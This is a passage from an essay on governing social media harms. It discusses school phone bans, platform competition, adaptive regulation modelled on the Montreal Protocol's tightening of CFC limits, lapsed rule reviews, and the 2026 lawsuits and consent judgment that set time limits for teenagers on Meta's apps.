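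A school phone rule covers every pupil at once, so it doesn't depend on finding a keen parent. Such rules have spread quickly. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, 34 American states now ban or limit phones in classrooms, and England's education department expects all schools to be phone-free by default.

The largest evaluation so far is *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (2026), in which Allcott, Baron and colleagues studied American schools that made pupils lock their phones in pouches. Phone use fell substantially. In the first year, pupils' well-being fell and disciplinary incidents rose, but in later years the effect on well-being became positive and the disciplinary problems faded. A one-year trial would therefore have made the policy look worse than it turned out to be. Average test scores hardly changed, and there was little evidence of any effect on attention in class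 or on online bullying.

Results from other countries are also mixed. A Norwegian study that Veramendi cites found that bans did not change average mental health, but girls used psychological services less and bullying fell. A British study found no benefit to mental health. Psychiatric News' *Banning smartphone in school may not do much for mental health* reports that the first year of restrictions in Brazil was not enough on its own to help young people who may have had a problem with screen use.

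School rules are a weak test of the trap because they stop when the school day ends. A pupil who stays off Instagram in the evening can still miss what her classmates post there, and the British study found that school restrictions made little difference to total daily screen time. The results do show that a rule that binds everyone can still achieve little if it covers too small a part of the problem. A Pew survey found that only 41% of middle and high school students supported classroom bans. Although pupils may dislike losing the phone's other uses, trapped users would presumably be more supportive.

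### The competitive trap among platforms

Companies can face a similar problem. Suppose a less compelling feed would cost a platform 5% of its revenue if every platform adopted it, but 20% if the platform acted alone, because users would switch to its rivals. A company willing to give up 10% of its revenue to reduce harm would accept a rule for everyone but would not make the change alone. A company that cared only about revenue would oppose the change in both cases. Competition can stop a well-meaning company from acting, but companies that never wanted to act can also use it as an excuse.

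Some evidence suggests that users would drift away, as some did to TikTok and YouTube in the 2020 experiment with a newest-first feed. Experiments like this may underestimate the loss because participants' friends do not move with them. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues found that people valued other social apps much more when everyone left TikTok than when only they left. If whole groups of friends left a platform that restrained itself, its rivals could gain more than an experiment on individuals would suggest.

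Meta's history suggests that the pressure depends on how much competition a company faces. In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that Facebook had begun showing fewer viral videos, which had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. Facebook lost about a million of its 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada that quarter, but the number soon recovered, and the company's revenue grew by 37% that year. Facebook was dominant, and could evidently show some restraint without lasting harm to its business. TikTok then became a serious rival, and in 2020 Instagram launched its own short videos, Reels. Meta told investors in 2022 that Reels earned less than its older formats, but it kept promoting them, apparently because it preferred losing some revenue to losing its users' attention to TikTok.

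This is suggestive, but it does not clearly show that a platform lost users because it alone limited engagement. Some corrections may reduce engagement only slightly, as the experiment with hostile posts on X suggested.

When restraint would cost companies money, they cannot easily agree on it among themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they offer. A regulator could impose the same limit on all of them. A legal settlement can also protect companies that act first. The American tobacco settlement of 1998 allowed the payments of companies that joined it to fall if they lost too much business to rivals outside it.

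The user trap also gives companies an incentive to attract users by making life worse for people who stay out. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments from people without an account and that X does not show them full threads. These features may have other purposes, such as preventing the mass copying of posts, but they also make staying out less appealing. More competition would not necessarily help, because a new platform would have the same incentive.

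### Who would gain from collective action

The evidence supports collective action most clearly for college students who use TikTok. A majority of those in the experiment would have paid for a shared break, but most users would not have left without payment even if others had been asked to leave. A binding arrangement would therefore probably work better than a pledge. However, 40% of the TikTok users and 54% of the Instagram users would not have paid anything for everyone to leave, and many of them would have lost something they valued. The break in the experiment was also limited to four weeks.

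The case that younger teenagers are trapped is plausible but indirect. They may feel even more pressure to be where their friends are, but the experiment included nobody under 18, and the English study mostly concerned younger children with no accounts. Australia's minimum age for social media is a better test because it could change what a whole age group expects of one another. There is almost no evidence of a trap for older adults. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense. They prefer rules aimed at the features that make non-users worse off, along with milder measures such as different notification defaults and perhaps moderate taxes.

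People who do not use the platforms also have a stake in the decision, although surveys of users leave them out. Some of their losses could be reduced without taking the platform away from anyone. For example, a university could require its clubs to announce events by email as well as on Instagram. If measures like this halved the loss from staying out in the table above, the student would lose at most 8 points by staying out, compared with 10 by joining. She would then stay out even if everyone else on campus joined.

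## Adaptive governance and the Montreal Protocol

A rule that binds everyone can free people from a product market trap, but it can also impose a mistake on everyone. Adaptive governance, in which rule-makers plan how they will revise their rules, makes such mistakes easier to correct. Its fullest example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty's first targets were far too weak, but governments had agreed in advance how to tighten them.

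### Origins of the idea

Collingridge preferred technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct. He also gave more detailed advice, some of which later writers have neglected, as Genus and Stirling show. When nobody knows what it would cost to remedy a mistake, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. He wanted societies to keep alternatives available and to prefer many small units to a few large ones. A country with fifty small power stations can close a bad one more easily than a country with two giant ones, though it gives up some economies of scale.

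Collingridge warned that inflexible systems can look safer than they are. In what he called the hedging circle, energy planners who fear shortages forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more energy, so the forecast seems to have been right.

Most of this advice is about choosing a technology, so it comes too late for one that billions of people already use. Collingridge did want continued public scrutiny of established technologies, but Genus and Stirling point out that he never explained who should count as an affected party or how they could gain real influence over more powerful interests.

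The Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling applied similar reasoning to the rules themselves. In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), he and his colleagues argued that people who manage forests or fisheries should treat each policy as an experiment, because they cannot predict how nature will respond. For example, if nobody knows how much fishing a salmon population can survive, a manager could allow heavy fishing on some rivers and light fishing on others, then compare the stocks. This approach became known as adaptive management.

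In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern (2003) extended the idea from managing nature to governing people. They argued that fixed rules are likely to fail because they place too much confidence in current knowledge and because people find ways to evade them. They preferred the word "governance" to "management" because the people who share a resource have different values and unequal power. A fishery manager with a single goal can run the experiment, but a government has to keep the consent of people who disagree about the goal. Social media is a problem of governance in this sense.

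The collapse of Canada's northern cod fishery shows that the power to revise a rule is not enough. Canada took control of the waters up to 200 miles from its coast in 1977, and in the 1980s government scientists believed that the cod were recovering. Officials set generous catch limits and subsidised new boats. But the scientists treated several cod populations as one and relied on catches from the offshore fleet. Fishermen near the shore were catching smaller and smaller fish and doubted the official estimates, which took no account of their experience. The stock collapsed. Officials could have changed the catch limits in any year, but they were working from bad data.

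### How an adaptive rule works

An adaptive rule goes through a cycle. A government sets a provisional rule and monitors what happens. It reviews the rule on a fixed date, or when an agreed event occurs, and then revises it by a procedure that everyone knows in advance.

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, consider air quality standards the best-developed example of planned adaptation in the United States. The EPA sets limits for six common pollutants in outdoor air and monitors the air across the country. The law requires it to review the science behind each limit every five years. Agency staff summarise the research, a committee of outside scientists checks the summary, and the head of the agency decides whether to change the limit.

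These reviews changed which particles the EPA regulates as well as how much of them it allows. The early limits covered airborne particles of all sizes, because officials were mainly worried about visible black smoke. Later studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, so the EPA began to regulate particles under 10 micrometres across and later those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues cite estimates implying that controlling particles accounts for about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all American regulation, though the uncertainty is very large.

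An event can also trigger a review. When an airliner crashes in the United States, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board go to the site, look for the cause and recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the board, certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the agency of resisting the board's advice. The board has since issued more than 10,000 recommendations on all forms of transport, and the authorities have adopted over 80% of them.

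In every programme that McCray and colleagues counted as a success, one body assessed the evidence and another decided whether to change the rule. This separation helps prevent a few experts from controlling a whole field, which Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe" problem after the toxicologist who dominated research on lead.

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who defended leaded petrol, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. CFCs seemed an excellent invention because, unlike the gases used in earlier refrigerators, they did not poison people or catch fire. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans and insulating foam and used them to clean electronics.

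In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. CFCs do not break down in the lower air, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and soon gives it up again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

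This kind of risk was difficult to control. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that nearly all of the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists found a new way that a supposedly harmless activity could cause harm. Such a claim is uncertain at first, and it threatens an established industry.

Consumers and individual countries acted first. Many Americans stopped buying sprays that contained CFCs, and in the late 1970s the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most of them. World production of the two main CFCs fell for several years, then rose as other uses grew, and by 1987 it was roughly back to its 1974 level. Consumers could easily switch to roll-on deodorant, but they couldn't buy an ordinary refrigerator without CFCs.

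In May 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone layer above their Antarctic station was about a third thinner in October, the southern spring, than in earlier decades. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area with less than 220 Dobson units of ozone (Kovac, 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*). That much ozone would form a layer 2.2 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C.

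In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level in 1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and cut it by 50% from mid-1998. Poorer countries had ten more years. The signatories were not yet certain that CFCs had caused the ozone hole, because the research flights that provided the best evidence were still under way that month.

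The 50% cut could not have solved the problem. In the late 1980s, the world's yearly emissions of CFC-12, the most abundant CFC, equalled about 5% of the amount already in the air. Only about 1% of that amount broke down each year, so the total was growing by about 4% a year. Halving emissions would have reduced the yearly addition to about 2.5%, and the total would still have grown by about 1.5% a year at first. Countries had to cut emissions by about 80% to stop the growth, and by more than that to reduce the total.

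### How governments tightened the treaty

The treaty requires its members to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and a third the available technology and its cost. Hundreds of scientists contribute to each assessment of the ozone layer, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The technology panel recruited many engineers from companies that used CFCs. These engineers could tell governments which uses industry could give up and how soon.

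The members can then change the treaty in two ways. An adjustment speeds up or deepens the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers. The members have always reached consensus on adjustments, but if they cannot, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the industrial and the developing countries. About six months after official notice, an adjustment binds every member, including any that voted against it, and national parliaments do not have to ratify it. To add a new group of chemicals, the members need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

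| Meeting | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFC use from mid-1998 | Ten more years |
| London, 1990 | End CFC use by 2000 | Ten more years |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFC use by 1996 and HCFC use by 2030 | CFC deadline stays at 2010 |
| Montreal, 2007 | End nearly all HCFC use by 2020 | End nearly all HCFC use by 2030 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFC use by 85% by 2036 | Cut HFC use by 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

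Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) were temporary replacements that do less damage to ozone. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many of them and do not damage ozone directly, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The correction had created a new problem, which governments addressed through the same treaty. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the treaty's Kigali Amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

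Atmospheric scientists later calculated that the 1987 cuts would only have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine, and that the targets in the 1992 revision were the first strong enough to reduce their levels. Dietz and colleagues compared the main CFCs with carbon dioxide. Before 1987, CFC concentrations were rising faster, but by 2003 they had roughly levelled off while carbon dioxide was still rising.

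### Bringing in the countries that stayed out

A treaty among rich countries would have been of limited use if factories had moved elsewhere. Members could not import CFCs from non-members from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more of the market. This is the reverse of the product market trap, because governments made staying out costly to spread a correction.

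Trade limits alone would have been hard on poor countries, which had contributed little to the damage. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay to convert factories and equipment in poorer ones. They set aside $160 million for the first three years and offered up to $80 million more if other countries joined, mainly to attract China and India, which both joined within two years. Every country eventually ratified the treaty. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

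### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The treaty faced a serious test in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that atmospheric CFC-11 had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was still leaking out of old buildings and refrigerators, but countries had reported almost no new production since 2010, so the increase suggested that somebody was making it illegally.

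Campaigners and journalists soon found foam manufacturers in China that were still using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 another team of scientists used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their level before the increase.

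Scientists caught the violation because they measured the air independently of what countries reported. Regulators of leaded petrol had no such check when they relied on research that the Ethyl Corporation paid for. But the scientists located the source partly by luck, because two of their stations were downwind of eastern China. Large parts of Africa, South America and Asia have no station nearby.

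The monitoring is now at some risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, also do not match countries' reported emissions. The members asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, a much weaker response than China's crackdown on CFC-11.

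### The state of the recovery

The Montreal Protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but CFCs last for decades in the air, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. Weather also makes the size of the hole vary from year to year. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its peak, it was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) attributes the greater loss to weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track.

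Either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the treaty, much as a one-year trial would have of the phone pouches in American schools. Review dates therefore need to allow enough time for a real trend to show.

The 2022 assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level in about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), emissions from feedstocks, together with space debris, could delay the global recovery by up to a decade, pushing it towards the 2070s. Feedstocks are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. The treaty exempts them because negotiators expected very little to escape, but the 2022 assessment found larger emissions than expected. The members could tighten the exemption, and whether they do will test if the treaty is still adaptive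 after almost forty years.

### Which features mattered

The treaty is collective because it binds every country, and because it penalised those that stayed out and paid for those that could not afford to join. It also limits the total quantity of each chemical, including CFCs, which avoids the problem seen in Mumbai, where growing fuel use cancelled out the benefit of lower lead content per litre.

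The Montreal Protocol's adaptive features are the assessments every four years, the independent measurements and the adjustment procedure. McCray and colleagues list the treaty among international agreements that plan for revision in light of new information.

The history of CFCs is a rough test of the claim that governance must be both collective and adaptive. The consumer boycotts and national bans of the 1970s were not worldwide, and production recovered. The 1987 targets were collective, but ozone-destroying chemicals would have kept accumulating if governments had left the targets unchanged. Reversing the trend took both collective action and later revisions to the targets.

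This is still one case, and part of the comparison depends on a calculation about what would have happened. A permanent, complete ban on CFCs in 1987 might have worked at least as well as the revised treaty. But governments would not agree to one because the cause of the ozone hole was uncertain and industry lacked substitutes for many uses. The power to revise the treaty let them start with a compromise and strengthen it as the cause became clearer and more substitutes became available.

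### Why ozone was an easier problem

Dietz and colleagues list conditions that make a shared resource easier to govern, including cheap and reliable monitoring, a moderate pace of change, a low cost of excluding outsiders, and users who support enforcement. CFCs met most of these conditions, but social media meets fewer.

| | CFCs | Social media feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | A small number of large platforms |
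| Substitutes | Did much the same job for the customer | Easy to build, but may earn less |
| Measurement | The amount of each gas in the air | No agreed measure of the harm |
| Pace of change | Factories and equipment took years to replace | Companies change their feeds constantly |
| Users | Wanted cold food and did not care about the refrigerant | Often like the feature that a rule would change |

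The small number of producers helped in two ways. Governments had few factories to watch, and the largest companies could expect to profit from the substitutes. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, supported international limits from 1986. It had the money and expertise to develop replacements, and a rule for everyone would prevent rivals from undercutting those replacements with cheaper CFCs. Social media also has few large producers, but Meta could not sell a calmer feed as a new product at a higher price.

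Measurement is probably the most important difference between regulating CFCs and regulating social media. Scientists in Tasmania and Ireland can measure the same CFC and get nearly the same result, without permission from a manufacturer such as DuPont. Social media researchers have no comparable single measure, and platforms control much of the data they need. A regulator could still monitor narrower quantities, such as how many hostile posts a feed promotes or how many children receive messages from strangers. That would make the rules easier to revise, but companies might improve the measured quantity without reducing the harm.

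Social media changes quickly, which strengthens the case for adaptive rules but also makes them harder to administer. The Montreal Protocol's four-year assessment cycle suited gases that stay in the air for decades. A platform can replace its whole ranking system within four years, so a detailed rule about the old one could be obsolete before its first review.

### Why reviews lapse

The Montreal Protocol is unusual because most attempts at adaptive rule-making make little progress. Parson remarks that the idea has suffered "the misfortune of descending into cliché". Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist who helped to develop adaptive management with Holling, reported in 1997 on 25 projects he had helped to plan. Only seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer reviewed the scientific literature in 2013 and found 54 projects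 that claimed to practise adaptive management, of which only 13 had published monitoring data to support the claim.

McCray and colleagues found a similar pattern in American government. They assembled 32 federal initiatives that reportedly involved reviewing existing rules, most of them about health, safety or the environment. Only five met their definition of planned adaptation, which requires a prior commitment to reconsider the rule from scratch and a systematic effort to collect new evidence for that review. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed their rules without studying the effects. The road safety agency actively studied its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which the studies had led to a change.

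These counts may understate how often people revise rules sensibly, since they can do so without publishing a paper about it, and McCray and colleagues describe their survey as preliminary. But the counts show that promising to review a rule does little by itself.

Money is one reason reviews lapse. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that they could barely afford to write new rules, let alone study old ones. American scientists used to reassess the recommended intake of vitamins and minerals about every five years, until the government stopped providing core funding in 1995. After that, the organisers had to find sponsors for each review, and the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine agencies.

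Officials also have a reputation to protect. Reopening a rule may look like admitting a mistake or giving in to pressure, and businesses may be slower to comply with a rule that could soon change. Interest groups may also oppose regular review, even though they often complain about existing rules. Companies may value stability more than accuracy, and campaigners may fear that richer opponents would win if the same dispute came back every few years.

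Once officials treat a rule as permanent, few people have a reason to pay for research on whether it works, and the lack of new evidence then makes a review seem unnecessary. For example, leaded petrol went back on sale in 1926 without a review date, and no one did the recommended follow-up research.

In the successful cases, someone outside the agency usually forced it to keep reviewing. Congress imposed the five-year review cycle on the EPA as a last-minute addition to a bill. The agency has often missed the deadline, and some reviews began only after opponents sued and a court ordered the agency to proceed. A legally required review, like the one in Australia's minimum-age law for social media, is therefore more promising than one a minister has only pledged, especially if outsiders can go to court if the review is not held.

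### Uncertainty and capture

Businesses object, with some reason, that they cannot plan around rules that keep changing. Some manufacturers that replaced CFCs with HCFCs had to convert their factories a second time, earlier than they had expected.

The Montreal Protocol kept such costs tolerable by announcing most deadlines years ahead and changing them through a procedure that companies could follow and often took part in. Companies knew when the next assessment was due and that the rules would probably become stricter, even though they did not know the exact targets. Demos Helsinki adds that a lack of rules can also unsettle investors. A platform that expects regulation but cannot guess its form may find planning harder than one that faces a known rule with a review in four years.

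Another worry is that every review gives lobbyists a new opportunity. Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that governments tend to let people overuse fisheries and similar resources, because political pressure leads them to interpret uncertain evidence optimistically. Adaptive rules seem especially vulnerable to this because officials can revise them repeatedly based on uncertain evidence.

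The record is mixed but better than this argument predicts. The EPA's reviews have tightened some air quality standards and relaxed others, and adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have generally made it stricter. Lobbying weakened one part of the treaty. Industrial countries agreed to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by 2005, but American farmers won exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of the country's 1991 use. The reviews that allowed these exemptions also let the other members reduce them year by year, and American growers had almost stopped treating soil with the chemical by 2017.

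A fixed rule also attracts lobbying, but concentrates it on a single decision, and if an industry wins, the result may last for decades. Public measurements and an assessment body that the industry does not control offer some protection. Adaptive rules also raise an accountability problem that these safeguards do not solve. Parson acknowledges that flexible controls would shift some power from elected lawmakers to experts. Few voters have strong opinions about refrigerants, but many would object if an expert panel could decide every few years which posts people see.

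### The free-innovation objection

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, the view that developers should go ahead and society should deal with harms as they appear. He complains that many scholars who call for early control never explain what it would involve. He thinks societies usually cope without a clear plan, by adapting to new technologies and reshaping them over time.

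This objection is strongest against a system that requires a licence for every new product, which the Montreal Protocol did not create. Companies had been selling CFCs for more than half a century by 1987, and the treaty left them free to invent substitutes. It also seems to have encouraged innovation. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when further American regulation began to look unlikely, and it resumed the work in 1986 as international limits became more likely. Electronics manufacturers learned to clean circuit boards with water-based products, or to solder them in ways that needed no cleaning, and some saved money.

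CFCs may have been a lucky case, because chemists already had a fair idea of which compounds might replace them. A rule can require an improvement that turns out to be impossible or very expensive. The ability to relax the rule is then as valuable as the ability to tighten it, so people who worry about innovation have good reason to want the rule reviewed.

Thierer suggested something similar in 2012, when he proposed that every new technology rule should expire after 18 months to two years unless lawmakers renew it. The two approaches differ mainly in what happens if nobody completes the review. Under Thierer's proposal the rule would disappear, so those who want it would have to prove their case again every two years, and a company could end the rule by delaying the review. Under the Montreal Protocol the existing limits stay in force until the members change them. Since so many reviews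 never take place, this choice may matter more than the review date. For a new technology whose harms are speculative, automatic expiry is reasonable, because an unnecessary rule might otherwise last indefinitely. Where there is good evidence of serious harm from a product that billions of people use, it is safer to keep the rule in force until a review shows that it should change.

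## Correction through the courts, from tobacco to Meta

The United States has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol for social media, so much of the pressure on platforms has come from lawsuits. A court can act once someone brings a valid claim, without waiting for a new law or a regulator. In 2026 such claims led Meta to accept a daily time limit for teenagers in most of the country.

### How a lawsuit can change a product

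A lawsuit can affect a company well before any verdict. In discovery, the stage before an American trial, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath. This eases the information problem by revealing the company's own data.

When many people make similar claims, courts usually try a few representative ones first, in bellwether trials. These verdicts don't bind the other plaintiffs, but they help both sides estimate what a claim is worth. If a company faces 1,000 similar claims, a jury awards $6 million in the first, and the company expects to lose a third of the rest on similar terms, it can expect to pay about $2 billion, plus legal costs. It may prefer to settle all the claims at once, and the plaintiffs can demand changes to the product as part of the settlement.

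If a judge enters the settlement as a consent judgment, it becomes a court order, and the court can punish the company for breaking it, though someone still has to notice the breach. Facebook accepted a similar order on privacy from the Federal Trade Commission in 2012, and the commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019 for violating it.

### The tobacco settlement of 1998

Smokers and their families filed about 800 cases against tobacco companies between 1954 and 1994, and the companies paid no damages. Jurors tended to think that smokers had chosen to take the risk. In 1994 Mississippi sued over an externality, arguing that taxpayers were paying to treat sick smokers even though they had not chosen that risk. More than 40 states eventually sued.

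Minnesota's case alone produced about 35 million pages of company documents. Papers from a California lawsuit included a 1975 R.J. Reynolds memo arguing that Camel needed a larger share of smokers aged 14 to 24. After that, the companies found it much harder to deny that they marketed to children.

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to continue paying after that. They stopped using cartoon characters, billboards and branded merchandise in their marketing, and closed the Council for Tobacco Research, through which they had funded research favorable to the industry. They also had to put documents from the state cases online, where researchers still use them.

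The yearly payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so they work much like a tax. On the day of the settlement, the largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, when a pack cost roughly $2. Smokers therefore bore much of the cost, but higher prices also discourage smoking, especially among teenagers.

The share of American high school students who smoked fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003 and 6.0% in 2019. States also raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors in those years, so the settlement explains only part of the decline. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from "truth", an advertising campaign funded by the settlement. In 2005 Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas where teenagers saw more of the advertisements with areas where they saw fewer, and attributed about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002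 to the campaign.

Other results were disappointing. The companies' spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, mostly on discounts that offset some of the price increase. States could spend the money as they liked, and in recent years they have put less than 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes into preventing smoking.

A cigarette maker that stayed out of the settlement could sell more cheaply than those that joined. The negotiators dealt with this in two ways. States passed laws that made outsiders pay a similar amount per cigarette into escrow, a locked account to cover any future claims against them. And if outsiders took more than two percentage points of the market from the signatories, the signatories could cut their payments by 3% for each further point, so a loss of five points would mean a cut of 9%. A state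 that had diligently enforced its escrow law was exempt from the cut, which gave every state a financial reason to enforce it.

Outsiders still grew from under 1% of the market in 1997 to about 8% in 2003, partly because of a loophole, later closed by the states, that let companies selling in only a few states recover most of their escrow money. The signatories claimed a reduction of more than $1 billion in their payments for 2003, and ten years later arbitrators were still deciding which states had enforced their laws well enough to avoid the reduction. The system was slow and led to disputes, but it did prevent the outsiders' cheaper cigarettes from taking over the market.

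### The verdicts and settlements of 2026

Social media companies have a defence that tobacco companies lacked. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over what the companies said about safety or how they designed their products.

New Mexico took Meta to trial mainly over the company's public statements. On 24 March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its platforms and imposed $375 million in penalties. If every state won as much per resident, the national total would be about $60 billion. This estimate is crude, because state laws differ and Meta would surely have won some cases.

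The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman known as K.G.M., as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. It awarded her $6 million. Her lawyers argued that the companies had made their services addictive through features such as endless scrolling, regardless of what the posts contained. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

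Critics of this theory doubt that design and content can be separated, since an endless feed of dull posts would hook nobody. If they are right, the design theory is partly a way around Section 230. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) calls Meta "a terrible company" but warns readers against celebrating the verdicts. Defenders of the theory can reply that the same posts may hold people longer in an endless feed than in one that stops after twenty, and that the company chooses which feed to use.

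MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the trial judge refused the companies' request to set the verdict aside. Meta then appealed, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). A higher court could still reject the design theory, which would lower the value of thousands of similar claims.

Most of the cases that followed ended without a verdict. A Kentucky school district, Breathitt County, was due to go to trial in June, but Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with it, according to Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*. Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, describes a Florida teenager who settled with the other three companies in July and then dropped his case against Meta days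 before the trial, which is little evidence either way about the merits of his case.

Thirty-three states brought a larger case against Meta in 2023, and 29 of them took it to trial, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture*. In June 2026 the federal court in northern California refused to decide the case in Meta's favor without a trial (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The trial began in Oakland on 18 August.

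The testimony showed why companies dislike such trials. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee, said the company's internal studies had found young users having harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted publicly. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that nudged teenagers to close the app. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states accused him of promoting the feature in public when few teenagers used it.

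Meta settled on 26 August, little more than a week into the trial. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

Two states stayed out of the settlement: New Mexico, which already had its verdict, and Florida, whose attorney general promised to hold Meta "accountable in Florida", as Orlando Weekly reports. Individuals and school districts also remain free to sue. On 30 October, Meta settled with an 18-year-old known as K.D.B. during jury selection in a Los Angeles court. She and a 16-year-old girl continued their case against Snap, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). The next federal bellwether trial is due in February 2027.

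### What Meta agreed to do

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the consent judgment on 26 August, the day the parties filed it, and it took effect on 27 August. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) sets out the terms in detail.

Meta must by default limit users under 18 to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can relax the limit. Time spent on messaging or on videos of at least 22 minutes doesn't count. If a teenager has several accounts, Meta must try to find them and count them together. Teenagers also can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., except for messages and settings. Notifications stop overnight and during school hours, except for security alerts and daytime messages.

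Other terms change what teenagers see. Meta must hide the number of likes on everyone's posts unless a parent agrees otherwise, and it must ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also offer teenagers a non-personalised feed of posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order, and repeat the offer every 90 days unless they turn the reminders off. The low use of "Take a Break" suggests that few will accept. The time limit and hidden likes are more promising because they apply by default.

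All of this depends on age assurance, meaning any method of checking or estimating a user's age. Within a year, Meta must apply such a method to every user in the participating states. Any commercial product it uses may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults. Meta's own methods have looser targets at first. New users whose age remains unchecked after 14 days get the teenage version, even if they say they are adults.

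An independent auditor will test Meta's compliance each year and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta (2026) says these reviews will continue for five years, although most of the terms last ten. The states could still go to court in the later years, but they would have less information.

Press reports give different totals for the payment. PPC Land adds up the figures in the exhibits attached to the agreement:

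| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed yearly instalments | $11.66 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
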